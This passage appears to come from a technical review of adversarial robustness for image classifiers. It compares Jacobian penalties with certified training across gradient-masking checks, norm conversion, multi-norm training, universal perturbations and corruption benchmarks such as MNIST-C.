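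Another check changes the loss that the attack maximises. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 10, 6 and 2 with the first class correct, the ratio is −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5, while the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. One of the two PGD variants in AutoAttack uses this loss.

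The remaining checks give the attack more steps or a larger budget. Accuracy should level off as steps increase, and reach zero once the budget is large enough to turn any image into any other. Hoffman and colleagues' ResNet-18 failed the larger-budget check under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

Passing one or two of these checks is not enough, as the history of JARN shows. Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, trained a classifier so that its input gradient would look like a natural image. A second network learned to tell these gradients from real photographs, and the classifier learned to fool it. The method therefore controls the appearance of the gradient and not its size, but Chan and colleagues also tested an ordinary input-gradient penalty. These are their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

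| Training, % correct | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 13.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 95.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform noise added to images | 94.0 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 19.7 | 7.48 |
| JARN | 93.9 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 27.6 | 15.5 |
| Adversarial, seven-step PGD | 87.3 | 56.2 | 55.5 | 47.3 | 45.9 |

Chan and colleagues used transfer attacks to check JARN for gradient masking. Twenty-step PGD examples made on an adversarially trained network left JARN with 76.7% accuracy, and examples made on a second JARN network left it with 17.4%. Attacking JARN directly lowered its accuracy further than either transfer attack, so they concluded that it does not rely on gradient masking. AutoAttack later reduced JARN's accuracy on the 10,000 test images to 0.26%.

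A gradient-free attack would not have exposed the problem either, because Square Attack alone left accuracy at 71.43%. Croce and Hein's self-adjusting PGD, a better gradient attack, exposed it by reducing accuracy to 2.06% with the usual cross-entropy loss and 100 steps. There was already a warning in the JARN row of the table, where accuracy was still falling by almost half each time the number of steps doubled. JARN also adds uniform noise to its training images, and noise alone accounts for all of its accuracy under FGSM and about half of it under 20-step PGD.

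The plain input-gradient penalty did no better than ordinary training under 10-step PGD. The penalty may have been too weak, since clean accuracy rose slightly instead of falling. Chan and colleagues' MNIST result is also doubtful. They report 98.1% accuracy for JARN under 40-step PGD at a budget of 0.3, compared with 0% for ordinary training, but none of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein attacked at that budget kept more than 93.96% accuracy.

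Penalties on how the gradient changes have held up better. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of the two CIFAR-10 networks from *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* by less than three points each, to 38.5% and 33.7%. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* had already tested its network with an unusually thorough attack, and AutoAttack left the reported accuracy unchanged at 52.8%.

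Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran the most complete set of checks on a network with a penalty on gradient size. Their Swin network for ImageNet gave these results at 4/255:

| Attack | Accuracy of the penalised network, % |
|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | about 54 |
| PGD, 100 steps, transferred from an adversarially trained network | 63.59 |
| AutoAttack | 51.58 |
| AutoAttack with twice the steps | about 51.56 |
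| AutoAttack with additional attacks | about 51.50 |

The ordinarily trained network had 0% under AutoAttack even at 1/255. In the penalised network, accuracy and loss both levelled off as PGD took more steps, and accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew. Nothing here suggests masking. (The run with twice the steps left Square Attack unchanged at 5,000 tries.)

Switching from 50-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of their penalised CIFAR-10 network by 7.1 points and that of their adversarially trained one by 6.8. If the penalty had masked gradients, its network should have lost considerably more.

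These results apply to the input-gradient penalty. No full-Jacobian penalty has yet been tested with a set of checks like the one in the table. For the full Jacobian, the experiments by Hoffman and colleagues and by Jakubovitz and Giryes predate AutoAttack, and Hosseini and colleagues report AutoAttack figures for networks whose clean accuracy is in doubt.

### Converting a guarantee from one norm to another

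A certificate extends to other norms, but the guaranteed radius can shrink a great deal. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius r guarantees only radius r in the ℓ2 norm. It covers every change of ℓ2 length at most r, because no entry of such a change can exceed r, but a longer change could put its whole length into one entry and fall outside the certificate.

In the other direction, a change whose entries are all at most $r/\sqrt{d}$ has a squared length of at most $d \cdot r^2/d = r^2$. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r thus guarantees $r/\sqrt{d}$ in the ℓ∞ norm. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 55.4:

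| Certificate for a CIFAR-10 image | Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius | Guaranteed ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 2/255 | 0.0078 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2, 0.25 | 1.15/255 | 0.25 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 |

An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 covers ℓ2 perturbations only up to a sixteenth of the usual budget of 0.5. An ℓ2 certificate at 0.5 transfers better, since it fully covers 2/255, the smaller of the two common ℓ∞ budgets. Covering 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

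Converting a certified radius from one norm to another gives a worst-case guarantee, and a verifier that works directly in the second norm can often prove a larger radius. For example, the average certified radii of Hosseini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks were about eight times as large in ℓ2 as in ℓ∞, while conversion from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 would guarantee only equal radii.

A Jacobian penalty that lowers the Frobenius norm should help more reliably against ℓ2 attacks than against ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ1 norm of a Jacobian row, which governs ℓ∞ attacks, can be up to 55.4 times the row's ℓ2 norm.

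### Training for several norms at once

Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, measured how much certified accuracy carries over in practice and then trained for two norms together. Their ℓ∞ loss is SABR. Their ℓ2 loss similarly runs an attack, but with an ℓ2 budget, and then applies IBP to a small box.

The simplest combinations use the larger of the two losses for each image, or train half of every batch with one loss and half with the other. The full method starts from the larger loss and adds two steps. The first, bound alignment, pushes the pessimistic leads for the two norms towards similar distributions across the classes. It uses only images that IBP already certifies in one of the norms. The second step compares each layer's update from certified training with its update from ordinary training, and mixes in some of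 the ordinary update where the two point in similar directions.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, and the last column counts images certified in all three norms.

| Training, % | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 1.0 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ loss only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| ℓ2 loss only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
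| Larger loss | 51.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 16.8 |
| Half of each batch | 53.0 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 34.6 | 24.0 |
| Full method | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| Fine-tuned from the ℓ∞ network | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

Certified training for one norm clearly does not give much certified accuracy in the other at these budgets. The full method fixes a good part of this at a fairly low price, giving up about two points of clean accuracy and two of ℓ∞ certified accuracy to gain 22 points in ℓ2. It still certifies only half as many images in ℓ2 as training for that norm alone. The fine-tuned network has the highest accuracy across all three norms, but it loses 11.6 points of clean accuracy. (The abstract presents 25.8% as the level reached on CIFAR-10, but this is the gain, from 3.5% to 29.3%.)

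The ℓ2 network's zero at 8/255 understates its robustness to ℓ∞ changes. By the conversion above, its certified accuracy of 56.5% also holds for every ℓ∞ change up to 2.3/255. Mao and colleagues certified about the same accuracy at 2/255 with plain IBP, but with 11 points less clean accuracy. The best hybrid losses certify about 64%.

On TinyImageNet, Jiang and colleagues report that certified accuracy across all three norms rose from 12.9% with the ℓ∞ loss to 23.5% with split batches. Nearly all of their certified figures on this dataset are whole multiples of 1/170, so they probably tested certification on only about 170 images. The gain would then be 18 images. The improvement is likely real, but the sample is too small to rank the multi-norm methods against each other.

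Their comparison includes neither an ordinarily trained network nor one trained with a Jacobian penalty. The closest cross-norm evidence for the penalty comes from Jakubovitz and Giryes, who report that their penalised networks were highly robust to DeepFool (an ℓ2 attack), FGSM (an ℓ∞ attack) and JSMA (which changes only a few pixels). Hosseini and colleagues ran AutoAttack in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with the reservations already given. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also ran PGD using the ℓ2 gradient direction, under which accuracy was 65%, but they kept the ℓ∞ limit, so this does not test a different norm.

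### Larger budgets in the same norm

A certificate guarantees nothing beyond its radius. Network A, for example, is provably safe below 0.225 but fails just above it. Robustness at larger budgets has to be tested, whichever objective was used in training.

The penalised Swin network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues keeps some accuracy when the attacker exceeds the budget used in training. They tested it with 100-step PGD at budgets up to 32/255, eight times the budget in its penalty. Its accuracy stayed above roughly 10%, a hundred times chance, for budgets below 12/255. The gap to adversarial training widened with the budget but stayed below ten percentage points. They did not run AutoAttack at these budgets, and it would probably lower the accuracies somewhat, as it did at 4/255.

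### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a network on a large share of images. It is more practical for an attacker than a change computed separately for each image, but it usually does less damage because the same pattern has to work on many images.

A certificate covers universal perturbations within its limit, since each of them is one of the allowed changes. For example, Mao and colleagues' IBP network for MNIST is certified correct on 93.8% of test images for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. At least that share must therefore remain correct when any single pattern within that limit is added to every image.

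A Jacobian penalty limits universal perturbations only to first order, but its form suits them well. For N images and one shared change δ, the total squared movement of the logits satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|J(x_i)\,\delta\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2^2 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \|J(x_i)\|_F^2$$

and the sum on the right is, up to a constant, the quantity that Hoffman and colleagues' penalty minimises. How close a universal perturbation can get to this limit depends on whether the images share their sensitive directions. Suppose the margin's gradient is (3, 0) at one image and (0, 3) at another. Separate changes of length 1 can lower each margin by 3, but a shared change that treats both equally can lower each by only 2.12. If both gradients are (3, 0), a shared change does as much damage as separate ones.

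*Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) derives similar bounds from the Jacobians of a set of images, and tests the penalty on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Networks trained with the penalty were up to four times as robust to universal perturbations as those trained without it, and performed no worse on clean images. This is encouraging, but both datasets are easy, and a large relative gain can still leave a network weak if it was very fragile to begin with. The experiments compare the penalty with adversarial training on universal perturbations, but not with certified training. Co, Martinez-Rego and colleagues extended the idea to ensembles in *Jacobian ensembles improve robustness trade-offs to adversarial attacks*, because defences against universal perturbations often reduce accuracy.

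### Noise, blur and other corruptions

Random noise is the one corruption for which the Frobenius norm is exactly the right first-order measure. If each input value receives independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|_2^2 = \sigma^2 \|J\|_F^2$$

Random noise does much less damage than an attack of the same length because it rarely points in a harmful direction. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical ℓ2 length of 5.5, which is 11 times the usual attack budget of 0.5. If a logit's Jacobian row has norm g, this noise moves the logit by about 0.1g, while the worst ℓ2 change within the budget moves it by 0.5g. Noise therefore has to be very large to cause mistakes, and at that size the linear approximation may no longer hold.

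This could explain a discrepancy in Hoffman and colleagues' results. On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty made networks more robust to white noise than the alternatives they tried, including training without it, but it made no visible difference on ImageNet, where images have nearly 200 times as many input values.

For certified training, the best evidence comes from Mao and colleagues, who tested their MNIST networks on MNIST-C, a version of the test set with 15 corruptions that were not used in training. The score was accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones.

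Certified training raised this score on most corruptions compared with ordinary training, but both certified and adversarial training failed on brightness changes. Certified training did better than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges, and worse on images with a stripe added. The effects, both good and bad, were often large. Networks with higher certified accuracy were not consistently better on corrupted images, and the budget used in training rarely mattered much.

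It makes sense that certified accuracy predicts little here. Moving a white digit on a black background sideways by one pixel can change some pixel values by nearly the full range, far more than a budget of 0.3 allows. The certificate does not apply to such an image, so any benefit must come from other effects of the training.

Mao and colleagues found similar patterns on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but their score, the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy, is harder to interpret there because a network can have a better ratio and still classify fewer corrupted images correctly. On MNIST every network has at least 98% clean accuracy, so the ratio is nearly the same as accuracy on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, their MTL-IBP network for 8/255 has 54.3% clean accuracy and the ordinary network has 91.3%. Even if corruption did not lower the certified network's accuracy, the ordinary network would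 classify more corrupted images correctly as long as it kept 60% of its clean accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues also computed certificates for some geometric changes. Averaged over three sets of changes to CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy was 28.1% for the ℓ∞ network, 12.2% for the ℓ2 network and 32.9% for the full multi-norm method. A plain weighted sum of the two losses did best, with 34.9%, although the paper credits the full method with the highest average. Some of these changes are very mild, with one set allowing rotations of one degree and brightness changes of 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale.

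Another test let attackers replace a patch of two by two pixels. On MNIST, the full method raised robust accuracy to 77.4%, from 68.9% for the ℓ∞ network. On CIFAR-10, both single-norm networks had 0% robust accuracy, the full method had 10.1% and split batches had 16.0%, but the other two combinations reached at most 0.2%. Training for several norms can evidently help against patches, but it doesn't do so reliably.

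None of these corruption tests includes both a Jacobian penalty and a certified loss. Mao and colleagues did not test the penalty, and Hoffman and colleagues' noise tests had no certified baseline, so the results do not show which objective is more robust to corruptions.

An architecture search could also account for such changes from the start. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation*, note that most searches for robust architectures consider only ℓ∞ attacks. They propose scoring candidates under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, adversarial changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, and sequences of these changes. Because every added attack slows the search, they measure which attacks give similar rankings and drop the redundant ones. Their scores use accuracy under attack, with no Jacobian norm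 or certified bound.
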